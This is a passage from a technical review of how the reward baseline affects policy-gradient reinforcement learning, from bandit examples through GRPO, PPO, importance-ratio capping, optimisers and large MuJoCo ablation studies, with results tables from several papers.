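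This baseline is lower than the average on hard questions and higher on easy ones. It always stays within the range of the scores, so it avoids the danger seen with two arms, where a baseline of −1 can reinforce the wrong answer and a baseline of 2 can penalize the right one.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus. They added the quantile to several existing recipes and changed no other settings. Most of these recipes build on DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose "Clip-Higher" rule lets a token's probability rise further in one round than it can fall. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after switching to the quantile with K = 0.4, on three sets of mathematics competition problems with 32 attempts per problem.

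| Recipe and model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher, 8 billion | 32.7 → 34.9 | 39.7 → 48.2 | 92.1 → 93.0 |
| CLIP-Cov, 8 billion | 33.0 → 37.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 87.4 → 90.2 |
| KL-Cov, 8 billion | 33.3 → 33.4 | 44.9 → 44.7 | 86.0 → 88.0 |
| GSPO, 30 billion | 31.2 → 32.5 | 43.8 → 47.5 | 90.0 → 89.4 |

Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds fell in only one, so the gains do not seem to have greatly reduced the variety of the models' attempts. The table has no measure of variation between training runs, though, and the smaller differences could easily be noise. The largest gain was 8.5 points on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues got a similar gain on the same problems, from 32.3% to 40.6%, with the ordinary average baseline by raising the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.26.

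The sweep over K gives more evidence about exploration. At K = 0.8, the baseline is 1 on any question the model gets right more than 20% of the time. Entropy and response length climbed, training became volatile, and accuracy levelled off early. At K = 0.2, the baseline is 0 unless the model succeeds more than 80% of the time. Entropy stayed low and training was stable, but accuracy improved little. Wu and colleagues suggest checking the entropy under the original baseline, then setting K to 0.6 if entropy is low and 0.4 if it is high.

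### Which direction the entropy moves

The sweep agrees with the bandit account, in which a higher baseline means more entropy. So does a second experiment, in which Wu and colleagues tested each half of their method separately. Under loose clipping (a limit of 0.28), where entropy tends to explode, ignoring the failures on hard questions did almost as well as the full method. Under tight clipping (0.20), where entropy tends to collapse, ignoring the successes on easy questions worked better. Both results fit the bandit account because punishing failures spreads probability out, while rewarding successes concentrates it.

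Wu and colleagues introduce their method with an argument that reverses the effect of a high baseline on exploration. They argue that a few high rewards can inflate the average, so that competent responses fall below it, training penalises useful exploration, and entropy collapses. With scores of 0 and 1, no correct response can fall below the average, because the average never exceeds 1. Even with other scores, the bandit account would predict that an inflated baseline spreads probability out.

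Their proof that entropy rises with the baseline also has a gap. It uses a formula for the change in entropy after one small update,

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π (r − b))

where η is the step size and the covariance is over the model's possible responses. Taken at face value, the formula makes ΔH increase with b. But it is valid only when the advantages average to zero under the policy, which means that b must be the value baseline. For any other b, the expected change in the logits includes a correction for the average advantage. Once that correction is in place, r − b becomes r minus the expected reward, and b disappears from the formula.

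The effect Wu and colleagues measured must come from something the formula leaves out, such as large steps, small groups, or training on responses from a slightly older copy of the model. Their experiments are decent evidence for their exploration setting, but the theorem adds little support.

### A low baseline for someone else's data

Unlike the results above, which favour a baseline that is not too low, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, advise against a high baseline in *off-policy* training, where the responses come from some other policy, such as an earlier version of the model. They study the plain REINFORCE update without importance weights. They prove that the trained policy improves on the one that produced the data if the baseline is no higher than that policy's expected reward. With a higher baseline, training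 approaches a policy that has lost most of its variety, and repeated rounds of training can converge early to an inferior policy.

In the three-arm bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, suppose a behaviour policy draws the arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which earns 0.52 on average. A new policy starts from the same probabilities and trains on these draws. The policy it converges to depends on the baseline, even when exact averages remove all sampling noise.

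| Baseline | Best arm | Middle arm | Worst arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 67% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

If the policy were trained on its own samples, the exact gradient would converge to the best arm from this start under all four baselines. Off-policy training doesn't reach the best arm in one round under any of them. With a baseline of 0, each arm's final probability is proportional to its share of the data times its reward. If the improved policy then collects new data for each further round of training, the odds of the best arm against the middle one grow by a factor of 1/0.7 per round. The two arms are about equally likely after five rounds, and the best arm has a probability of about 97% after fifteen. With a baseline of 0.6, the best arm's probability falls to zero in the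 first round, so no later data will contain it.

The guarantee covers only improvement over the data. A baseline of 0.45 satisfies the condition because it is below 0.52, but training still ends with a policy that picks only the middle arm. That policy earns 0.70, which is better than 0.52, but it no longer picks the best arm.

The baseline can do this because its effect on the expected update cancels only when the data is sampled from the current policy. Otherwise, lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the data's average score to the expected update, which raises the probability of every response in the data regardless of its reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) accordingly treats the method as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that imitates an older version of the policy. In the row for −1, the imitation term dominates and the policy barely moves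 away from the data.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) objects that a baseline cannot guarantee stable off-policy training without putting performance at risk, because the baseline must in general be as low as the lowest reward. In the example the lowest reward is 0, which happens to be a good baseline. If a fourth arm had a reward of −1, the baseline would have to be −1 by the same rule.

### Why the advice reverses

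The two recommendations address different dangers. On-policy, a low baseline is risky because each update changes which actions the policy samples, and those samples determine the next update. With fixed data, an action's share of the data stays the same however probable the policy makes it, so with a low enough baseline the reinforcement stops once the policy matches the reward-weighted data.

A high baseline is less risky on-policy than on fixed data. On-policy, an action is sampled less often as its probability falls, so the updates stop suppressing it. The new samples are also rewarded, which shows whether the probability moved to better actions. In fixed data, a failed action keeps appearing at the same rate. With the baseline of 0.3 in the example, the worst arm's logit keeps falling by a constant amount per update long after its probability is negligible. For a language model, much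 of the displaced probability can go to responses that are not in the data, and no reward corrects the model if those are worse.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, connect the low baseline to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Pessimism means distrusting actions that the data rarely cover, because the agent can easily overestimate their value. Cao et al. show that when the method also penalises distance from a reference model, lowering the baseline is equivalent to optimising against the least favourable reward estimate that still fits the data.

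Lowering the baseline also relaxes the guarantee's requirements on the data. With the group average as the baseline, their bound requires data that cover every policy the training might consider. With the lowered baseline, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, even if they cover few others. In their theorem, the baseline is lowered by an amount proportional to 1/√n for n prompts, so less pessimism is needed with more data. The analysis depends on the distance penalty, which Arnal and colleagues discuss only as an extension, so it supports a close variant of the original algorithm.

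This off-policy advice is consistent with the earlier result from Chung and colleagues that sampling from a separate policy makes every bounded baseline safe, because that result assumes importance weights, which restore the cancellation. For a whole text, the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and Cao and colleagues note that its variance typically grows exponentially with the length. Language-model trainers therefore tend to leave the weights out, and the level of the baseline then affects which policy training moves toward.

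So far the gains in practice look modest. Arnal and colleagues report supporting results from bandits and from language models trained on reasoning tasks. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a rival method, includes an independent comparison on off-policy data. Accuracy averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems was 48.4% with the lowered baseline and 46.4% with GRPO. The lowered baseline did better on four sets, including one of school-level word problems (85.8% against 80.4%), and worse on the three competition sets that Wu and colleagues also used, such as AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

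Most language-model training falls between the two cases, because the model learns from responses that a slightly older copy of itself wrote. Adjusting the baseline there changes both how fast the policy commits to particular responses and how strongly it imitates the older copy. A uniform shift has no effect, however, if the program later subtracts the batch average from the advantages, which is a common normalisation step.

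## Where practical algorithms make the expected update depend on the baseline

In off-policy training without importance weights, the level of the baseline changes which policy training moves towards. Many algorithms that practitioners call on-policy have a milder form of the same dependence. The proof that the baseline averages out assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action, that the sampling probabilities match the policy or exact weights correct for the difference, and that the algorithm adds (r − b) times the score to the parameters without altering it. Most algorithms in use break at least one of these assumptions, so the convergence theorems for the ordinary gradient don't cover them.

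### Group means and leave-one-out means

GRPO sets each response's baseline to the average reward of its group, which includes the response's own reward. The baseline therefore varies with the sampled response, so the step in the proof that pulls b out of the sum fails. Subtracting this baseline still only rescales the expected update. With G responses in a group, a reward minus the group average equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between that reward and the average reward of the other responses, which is the valid *leave-one-out* baseline.

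Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group average gives the correct response an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong response −0.25. Subtracting the leave-one-out average gives them 1 and −0.33. Each advantage under the group average is 3/4 of its leave-one-out value, so the average update has the same direction but is a quarter shorter. Han and Hu call the two methods practically equivalent because adjusting the learning rate can make up for the difference.

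Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) argue in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the group average becomes biased in tasks with several turns and a reward at each. At every turn, it subtracts the expected total reward from the start of the task, although some rewards have already arrived. This biases the advantage at each turn but, on-policy, not the average update. The past rewards and the starting value are both fixed before the agent draws its next action, so they cancel in expectation like any other baseline and only add variance.

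Subtracting the group's average weight changes the objective if each response's weight depends on the other responses in its group. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses weights that add up to the group's highest reward, so that training favours the best of several attempts. It proves that subtracting the average weight turns the gradient for groups of N into the gradient for groups of N − 1. With groups of two, training then maximises only the ordinary expected reward.

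### Capped importance ratios

Language-model training usually uses one program to write responses and another to compute gradients. The two programs can give the same text slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, and the writing program often runs an older copy of the model. The *sampler* is the policy that writes the responses, and the *trainer* is the policy being trained. Weighting by the importance ratio, which is the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, corrects the difference exactly, but the ratio can be very large for rare tokens, so practitioners cap it.

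Suppose in the two-arm bandit the sampler draws each arm half the time, while the trainer now picks the good arm 80% of the time. The trainer's score is 0.2 for the good arm and −0.8 for the bad one.

| Weight on each draw | Weighted score, good arm | Weighted score, bad arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio (1.6 and 0.4) | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Ratio capped at 1.2 (1.2 and 0.4) | 0.24 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
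| No ratio (1 and 1) | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

Capping the ratio breaks the proof at the step that replaces probability times score with ∇π(a). The good arm's sampling probability times its ratio should be 0.8, but the cap reduces it to 0.6. The weighted score then averages −0.04 instead of zero, so subtracting a baseline b adds 0.04b to the expected update.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected update under the cap is 0.12 + 0.04b, while the exact gradient is 0.16. Raising the baseline from 0 to 1 therefore makes the step a third larger. A baseline of −4 makes the expected update −0.04, which points towards the worse arm, and so does using no baseline with rewards of 5 and 4. If the trainer kept reusing these draws, the good arm's probability would settle at 0.75 until new data arrived.

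Some methods leave out the ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that this removes the variance caused by large ratios but generally biases the estimate. In the example, the baseline's effect on the expected update grows from 0.04b to 0.3b.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, which caps the ratio at 1, describes a negative baseline as acting like a soft penalty for moving away from the sampler, and a positive one as making the policy more deterministic. This is the reverse of the exploration effect that Chung and colleagues found, which comes from the randomness of individual draws, whereas the effect of the cap remains under exact averaging.

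### Centring the reward or the score

Han and Hu propose a different target for the estimate. Write s̃ for the score times its capped ratio. Instead of the average of R s̃, they estimate the covariance between reward and weighted score under the sampler:

Cov(R, s̃) = E[R s̃] − E[R] E[s̃]

Adding a constant to every reward changes both terms by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. In the example with rewards 1 and 0, the covariance is 0.12 − 0.5 × (−0.04) = 0.14. With rewards 5 and 4, it is −0.04 − 4.5 × (−0.04), which is also 0.14. The exact gradient is 0.16, so the covariance form removes the dependence on the baseline but not all the bias from the cap.

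An algorithm can compute this covariance by subtracting either the average reward or the average weighted score. If it applies one ratio to each whole response, the group-average baseline is enough, and Han and Hu prove that also centring the score changes nothing.

Most systems apply a ratio to each token instead, and then subtracting the group average is not enough. Suppose half the responses open with a correct step and always score 1, and the other half open with a mistake and always score 0, so the group average is about 0.5. The next word is one of two filler words, and the choice between them does not affect the score. The sampler gives each word a probability of 50%, the trainer gives them 80% and 20%, and the ratio is again capped at 1.2. After a correct opening, both filler words have an advantage of 0.5, so the expected update to the trainer's preference for the first word is 0.5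 × (−0.04) = −0.02. After a mistake, the advantage is −0.5 and the expected update is +0.02. Training therefore weakens an irrelevant preference after a correct opening and strengthens it after a mistake.

A critic that gave the exact expected reward after each opening would cancel this. Subtracting the average weighted score at each position would also cancel it, and is feasible because that average is a sum over the vocabulary. Han and Hu recommend this *score centring* whenever a system caps token-level ratios. Once the score is centred, any constant baseline affects only the variance of the update, not its average. They expect the minimum-variance baseline for language models to lie above the average reward, because longer responses have scores with larger norms and tend to earn more. Their paper is purely theoretical.

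### Drift towards the sampler

Marek and Ryabinin (2026) introduce score centring in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. They split the expected update for one token into a *signal*, the covariance between reward and score, and a *drift*, the average reward times the average score. The drift is the previous section's pull towards imitating the sampler. The baseline affects only the drift, because it shifts the average reward.

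If the sampler is fixed, the trainer stops drifting towards it once the two match. But in online training the sampler is a distorted copy of the trainer, for example because it stores numbers at lower precision. Each update pulls the trainer towards this copy. The system then makes a new copy with the same distortion, so the error accumulates.

The two-arm bandit shows how far this can go. Suppose the sampler always understates the odds of the good arm by a factor k, and the algorithm uses no ratio. The expected update is then a positive number times

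k (r_good − b) − (r_bad − b)

With rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline, this is 2k − 1. If k is below one half, training moves towards the bad arm from every starting point. With any baseline between the two rewards, it moves towards the good arm from every starting point. Here the baseline determines the final policy of the ordinary gradient, even without sampling noise.

A factor of one half is a severe distortion, but a much smaller distortion is enough when the rewards are close. If a token raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 51%, then with no baseline, understating its odds by 2% cancels the advantage. Most tokens in a long response probably change the chance of a correct answer by even less.

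Marek and Ryabinin tested how the level of the reward affects training stability. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on an arithmetic game and added a small fixed error to the sampler's parameters. Online training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, and most stable when they subtracted the group average. With fixed data the order reversed, and only training with the 1 and 0 rewards was stable.

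In their analysis, subtracting the group average shrinks the drift but does not remove it, so a further correction could still help. To test such corrections, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and stored the sampler's numbers at progressively lower precision. All runs used the group average as the baseline. The table gives accuracy on the training problems, and "cache" means the sampler's memory of the text so far.

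| Sampler | No correction | Truncated ratios | Score centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | similar | similar |
| The same, with a 4-bit cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Correcting for the drift made no visible difference over 800 steps with mild rounding, but with severe rounding, training succeeded with the correction and collapsed without it. Marek and Ryabinin chose such severe rounding because differences between the methods emerged too slowly to measure in milder versions. They argue that mild rounding would do the same damage over longer training, which is plausible but not tested in these runs.

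Another remedy is to penalise distance from a reference model. Cao and colleagues prove that, in language-model training, the expected off-policy update leaves the best policy unchanged only if it uses either full importance weights or a distance penalty with one particular baseline. At the best policy under such a penalty, every response has the same penalised return. If the baseline equals that return, every advantage is zero, so the update is zero wherever the data came from.

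In the two-arm bandit with an evenly split reference model and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy picks the good arm 73% of the time, and the reward minus the penalty is 0.62 for both arms. If the data are also evenly split and the baseline is 0.12, every advantage is 0.5. The expected update is then about −0.12, which moves the policy away from the optimum.

### PPO clipping and the sign of the advantage

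PPO collects a batch of experience and makes several passes over it. It maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage, ρ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent drew it, and ε is commonly 0.2. If A is positive, the sample stops contributing once ρ rises above 1 + ε. If A is negative, it stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. On the first pass ρ is 1 everywhere and the baseline cancels as usual. On later passes, the sign of the advantage decides which samples still count, and the baseline sets that sign. The update is then no longer linear in r − b.

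The table uses the two-arm bandit with rewards 1 and 0. Training starts at p = 0.5, the agent draws one arm, and PPO makes enough small passes to reach the clipping limit.

| Baseline | p after drawing the good arm | p after drawing the bad arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

A single ordinary update moves the logit by 0.25 on average under all four baselines. With clipping, the baselines of −1 and 2 produce no average progress. With a baseline of −1, the good arm has an advantage of 2 and the bad arm an advantage of 1, so an ordinary update would move the logit twice as far after a draw of the good arm as after a draw of the bad arm. Clipping stops both moves at the same distance, so the update depends only on the sign of the advantage, which is positive for both arms.

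Starting from p = 0.4, the average p after one such round is 0.36 with the baseline of −1, 0.44 with 2 and 0.50 with 0.5. On average, a low baseline now moves the policy towards the more probable arm, and a high one moves it towards an even split. This may partly explain why the quantile baselines described earlier change entropy, since most of those recipes clip ratios in a similar way.

The example exaggerates the effect. If the batch contains many draws from the same state, with both arms in proportion, p ends close to 0.6 under all four baselines. Practical runs also use few passes and small steps, so many samples never reach the limit. But an agent with a large state space may see each state only once, which is closer to the single draw. Mishra and colleagues leave clipping out of their analysis of GRPO because they regard it as affecting only the size of the optimisation step, but that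 is true only on the first pass.

### Normalised advantages

PPO implementations usually subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any uniform shift in the baseline. Without it, such a shift can have a large effect off-policy.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyzes the effect of a uniform baseline offset δ when scores are 0 or 1 and a share p of the responses is correct. Raising the baseline from p to p + δ gives the correct responses a total weight of p(1 − p − δ) and the wrong ones (1 − p)(p + δ). With an offset of 0.01, the wrong responses get about 4% more total weight than the correct ones when p is 0.5, but about twice as much when p is 0.01.

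Subtracting the mean advantage doesn't remove critic errors that differ between states, so these errors affect the standard deviation that normalisation divides by. Suppose the true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the critic is 5 too high in half the states and 5 too low in the rest. The errors average to zero, but the measured advantages have a standard deviation of about 5. Normalisation then makes the useful part of every update about ten times smaller than it would be with a perfect critic, so the quality of the baseline changes the effective learning rate.

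The standard deviation also depends on which actions the agent drew, so it cannot be factored out of the average in the proof. In the two-arm bandit, if a share x of a batch drew the good arm, the update is x(1 − x) after subtracting the mean and √(x(1 − x)) after also dividing by the standard deviation. The division makes the step twice as large at x = 0.5 and about ten times as large at x = 0.99. The steps still shrink near a deterministic policy, but more slowly than those of the ordinary gradient, and the ordinary gradient's convergence proofs rely on how fast its steps shrink.

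GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each question's group, which changes the relative weight of the questions. With large groups, this doubles the weight of a question that the model answers correctly half the time, and multiplies the weight of one it answers correctly 1% of the time by about ten. Training therefore maximises something other than average accuracy. These weights follow from the formulas, and the next section covers ablation studies of how much normalisation affects performance.

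### Adam and gradient clipping

*Gradient-norm clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a set limit before it updates the parameters. The proof that baselines don't change the expected update then fails, because the average of the clipped gradients can differ from the clipped average. In the two-arm bandit at p = 0.5, a baseline of −1 gives updates of +1 and −0.5, which average +0.25. With a limit of 0.5, they become +0.5 and −0.5, which average zero. A baseline of 2 also averages zero after clipping, while baselines of 0 and 0.5 keep their average of +0.25.

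Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the policy stayed at p = 0.5, Adam's average step would be 1 times the learning rate with a baseline of 0.5, 0.71 times with no baseline, and 0.32 times with a baseline of −1 or 2. These baselines change only the gradient's variance, as the textbook view would suggest, but Adam's divisor grows with that variance, so the average step shrinks. With many parameters, Adam rescales each one separately, so the baseline can also change the direction of the average step.

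*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) tests a more extreme rule. It sets the step size to √(ε/(‖g‖² + 10⁻¹²)), where g is the gradient, so that nearly every update has length √ε. On a bandit with single draws, the rule can get trapped on the bad arm, as the natural gradient can. With a baseline of −1, each draw of the bad arm lowers the logit by √ε however small the good arm's probability p has become, so p shrinks exponentially. Once p is below about one in a million, the 10⁻¹² term makes the steps shrink again. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the rule then behaves like the ordinary gradient with a step size of 1,000. Such a run will escape in theory, but it would take impractically long.

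Kumar and colleagues' experiments make the baseline look much better than this example does. An agent bids in five auctions per episode against a rival who always bids 5. The winner pays its own bid, and the highest possible total reward is 25. If the agent's bids fall below 5, it loses every auction and earns exactly 0. REINFORCE without a baseline then learns nothing, a state they call "zero collapse".

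They trained REINFORCE with and without a learned value baseline, using three random seeds at each of three step sizes. The table counts the runs that averaged a reward of at least 5 over the last 100 rounds. "Smooth output" means the network's last layer uses a function without the flat region of the standard one.

| Optimiser and network | Without baseline | With baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps, standard output | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
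| Plain gradient steps, smooth output | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fixed-length steps, standard output | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Adam, smooth output | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The optimiser and the output layer mattered far more than the baseline, which did not change the count in any row. The baseline did help in one setting, with plain steps, a smooth output and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. There, runs without a baseline kept dropping out of the high-reward region, and adding one greatly reduced these drops.

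Nonlinear optimisers therefore make the expected update depend on the baseline, but this experiment did not detect a large effect. Each update used 250 bids, which makes the direction of the gradient much less random than in the single-draw examples. The test could also miss moderate differences, because a run could fall from a reward of 20 to 6 and still count as a success, and each setting had only three seeds.

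### Critics that change the policy directly

A critic leaves the expected update unchanged only if its output is used solely as a subtracted baseline. In many programs, the policy and the critic share the early layers of one network, so the error signal that trains the critic also changes the policy.

Fitting a critic can change the policy when the two share parameters. For example, in a two-arm bandit, a single number h could be both the logit of the first arm and the critic's estimate of the reward. If both arms give a reward of 1, the expected policy gradient is zero whatever the baseline. But fitting the critic moves h from 0 to 1, which raises the first arm's probability from 50% to 73%. If both arms gave −1, it would fall to 27%. The level of the reward, which a baseline should remove, therefore determines the policy. Real networks have many shared features and can adjust the layers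 that use them, so the effect should be much weaker there.

Separate policy and value networks can still interact through the optimiser. When Kumar and colleagues used fixed-length steps with a learned baseline, they computed the length of the gradient over both networks together. If the value network's gradient is ten times as long as the policy's, the policy gets only about a tenth of the fixed step length. This may explain why, with the smooth output and the smallest step length, learning was slower with the baseline, and one run with it stayed at a low reward.

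The largest effect in these experiments comes from using the critic to predict later rewards. In the usual *actor-critic* method, the advantage is r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, s is the current state, s′ is the next state and V is the critic's estimate. V(s) is an ordinary baseline, but V(s′) depends on the action, so its errors do not average out of the expected update. At the two larger step lengths of the combined treatment, all six REINFORCE runs with a value baseline reached a reward of about 20 and stayed there, while five of the six actor-critic runs improved and then collapsed.

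Kumar and colleagues reran a training run that had collapsed and examined the critic in a state with two auctions left. Under the current policy, bidding just below the rival's bid of 5 was worth about 10, and bidding just above it about 15. The critic's predictions implied values of about 0 and −5, so the average update pushed the policy towards the losing bid. They picked this single checkpoint because it was close to the collapse, so it shows how a critic can reverse the direction of learning but not how often this happens.

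## What large ablation studies of deep reinforcement learning show

In an *ablation study*, researchers change or remove parts of a system and measure the result. The bandit theorems and the formulas for practical algorithms suggest several ways a baseline could matter, and ablations of neural-network agents should show how large the effects are. Four well-known studies from 2018 to 2020 used the same test problems, in which robots learn to move forward in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots are Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Most of the agents learned with PPO or its predecessor, *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which takes a natural-gradient step and limits how much each update changes the action probabilities.

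These studies and the ones that followed them consistently find that the critic's quality matters a great deal, but they almost never compare baselines in a way that would distinguish between the three views.

### How much noise a learned critic removes

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how close the sampled updates of PPO and TRPO come to the expected update. They estimated one policy's gradient ten times from separate data and compared the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They approximated the true gradient with an estimate from ten million state-action pairs. With the usual 2,000 pairs per update, the estimates matched the true gradient poorly, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The match got worse on harder tasks and later in training,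 yet the agents kept improving.

They then compared three baselines: the learned critic, no baseline, and a near-exact value function fitted to five million pairs. The learned critic predicted its own training targets well, but its values on Walker2d were off by about 50%. The near-exact value function gave much less noisy gradients than the critic. At 2,000 pairs, the critic's gradients were only slightly less noisy than those with no baseline, but agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with the critic.

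A small rise in the cosine similarity between gradient estimates can correspond to a large drop in variance. In a network with many parameters, the average similarity between two independent estimates is about 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the noise-to-signal ratio, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 means that ρ has fallen from 19 to 9. The textbook view can therefore explain at least part of the tenfold gap. The comparison may also have removed more than a baseline. In the variance measurements, "no baseline" meant replacing advantages with plain returns, which also discards the critic's predictions of later rewards. If the agents without a baseline were trained that way, the gap measures the value of the whole critic. Ilyas and colleagues ask whether the critic does more than reduce variance, but they leave the question open.

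*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the gradient into three parts, which come from the states the agent visits, the action it picks in each state, and everything that happens afterwards. A baseline affects only the part from the choice of action. In a simple task of moving a point across a plane, subtracting the exact value function removed most of that part, and the remainder was much smaller than the variance from later events. Later events also dominated the variance on Humanoid with plain returns.

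The bandits in the earlier sections mostly have fixed rewards and a single state, so all of their variance comes from the choice of action. Baselines have the most influence in this setting. In a long task, much of the noise remains even with a perfect baseline.

Practitioners reduce the noise from later events with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). It averages advantage estimates that use one observed reward, two observed rewards and so on. Each estimate relies on the critic for the rest of the episode. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the longer estimates get. With GAE on Humanoid, Tucker and colleagues calculated that an ideal extra baseline would reduce the total variance, but the extra baselines they trained did not reduce it.

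Tucker and colleagues concluded that improving the critic was a better use of effort than adding another baseline. The simulated episodes have a fixed length, so the expected return must shrink towards the end, but most critics do not account for how much time is left. The researchers built a critic that does, and over five seeds TRPO with this critic outperformed TRPO with either kind of extra baseline.

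### Gains that came from the code

Several papers from 2017 and 2018 reported large gains from baselines that depend on the action. Such a baseline changes the average update, so these methods add a correction term to restore it. Tucker and colleagues checked the published code.

The Q-Prop code divided the main term of the gradient by its standard deviation but not the correction term, so the two no longer balanced and the gradient was biased. This version beat TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid over ten seeds, but when Tucker and colleagues normalised both terms, Q-Prop performed about the same as TRPO. Another paper reported variance reductions of up to a factor of a million, but its critic had trained too little, and adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline gave a comparable reduction. Its code also fitted the baseline to the same batch used for the update, which biases the gradient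 because a flexible enough network can memorise the returns and shrink every advantage towards zero. This biased version did best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

These results partly support the textbook view, because the action-dependent and ordinary baselines had similar variance and earned similar rewards once they were unbiased. But the original gains were real, and they came from a baseline design that changed the expected update. Clipping and normalisation have the same kind of effect in the two-arm examples of the last section.

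In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues investigated why PPO beats TRPO. The standard PPO implementation contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, including dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation, limiting how far the critic's estimates can move in one update (*value clipping*), and lowering the learning rate over time. They trained both algorithms with and without such additions, using at least 80 agents for each average in the table.

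| Robot | TRPO | TRPO with additions | PPO without additions | PPO with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The additions raised the average reward by 9% to 76%. Switching from TRPO to PPO changed it by −22% to +15%. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions performed best of the four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still teaches this result and draws the lesson that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

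Engstrom and colleagues also tested all 16 combinations of four of the additions on Walker2d and Humanoid, with five seeds and the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, weight initialization and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference. Reward scaling is not a baseline, because it subtracts nothing, but it makes the critic's targets easier to fit. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) supports that explanation. Reward scaling helped ordinary policy gradient when the critic took 1 or 10 training steps per round, but had no significant effect when it took 100. So at least one of the additions worked by improving the critic.

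### A quarter of a million agents

Changing one setting at a time can mislead because settings such as the learning rate and batch size interact. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) therefore implemented more than 50 design choices in a single program and sorted them into eight groups. For each group, they drew random combinations of its settings and kept everything else at a competitive default. They trained over 250,000 agents on the five robots, including 60,000 for the group on advantage estimation (4,000 random combinations per robot, with three seeds each).

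For each setting, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores among the combinations that included it. This is roughly the score an engineer could expect after tuning the group's other settings with about 20 random tries. The table gives their findings on the critic and the advantages.

| Design choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Advantage estimator | GAE and V-trace (a relative of GAE with capped importance ratios) beat estimates that look a fixed number of steps ahead, and did not differ significantly from each other |
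| Weight λ on longer estimates | 0.9 worked well on every robot |
| Critic's training loss | Squared error beat the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight, on every robot |
| Value clipping | Hurt performance at every threshold |
| Normalising the critic's targets | Crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, slightly helpful on Hopper and Ant, clearly harmful on Walker2d |
| Normalising advantages in each small batch | Little effect |
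| Separate networks for policy and critic | Better on four of the five robots |

Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that the scale of the critic's targets matters so much because it changes how fast the critic learns, but they were not sure. The 2025 finding on reward scaling fits that explanation.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of subtracting a baseline, because every agent also used its critic for other purposes. In the advantage-estimation group, the program collected experience in fragments of 8 to 32 steps from episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and used the critic's prediction to estimate the rest of each return. Even the estimator with a nominal horizon of a million steps therefore used at most 32 real rewards. No agent trained without a critic, or with a baseline deliberately set too high or too low.

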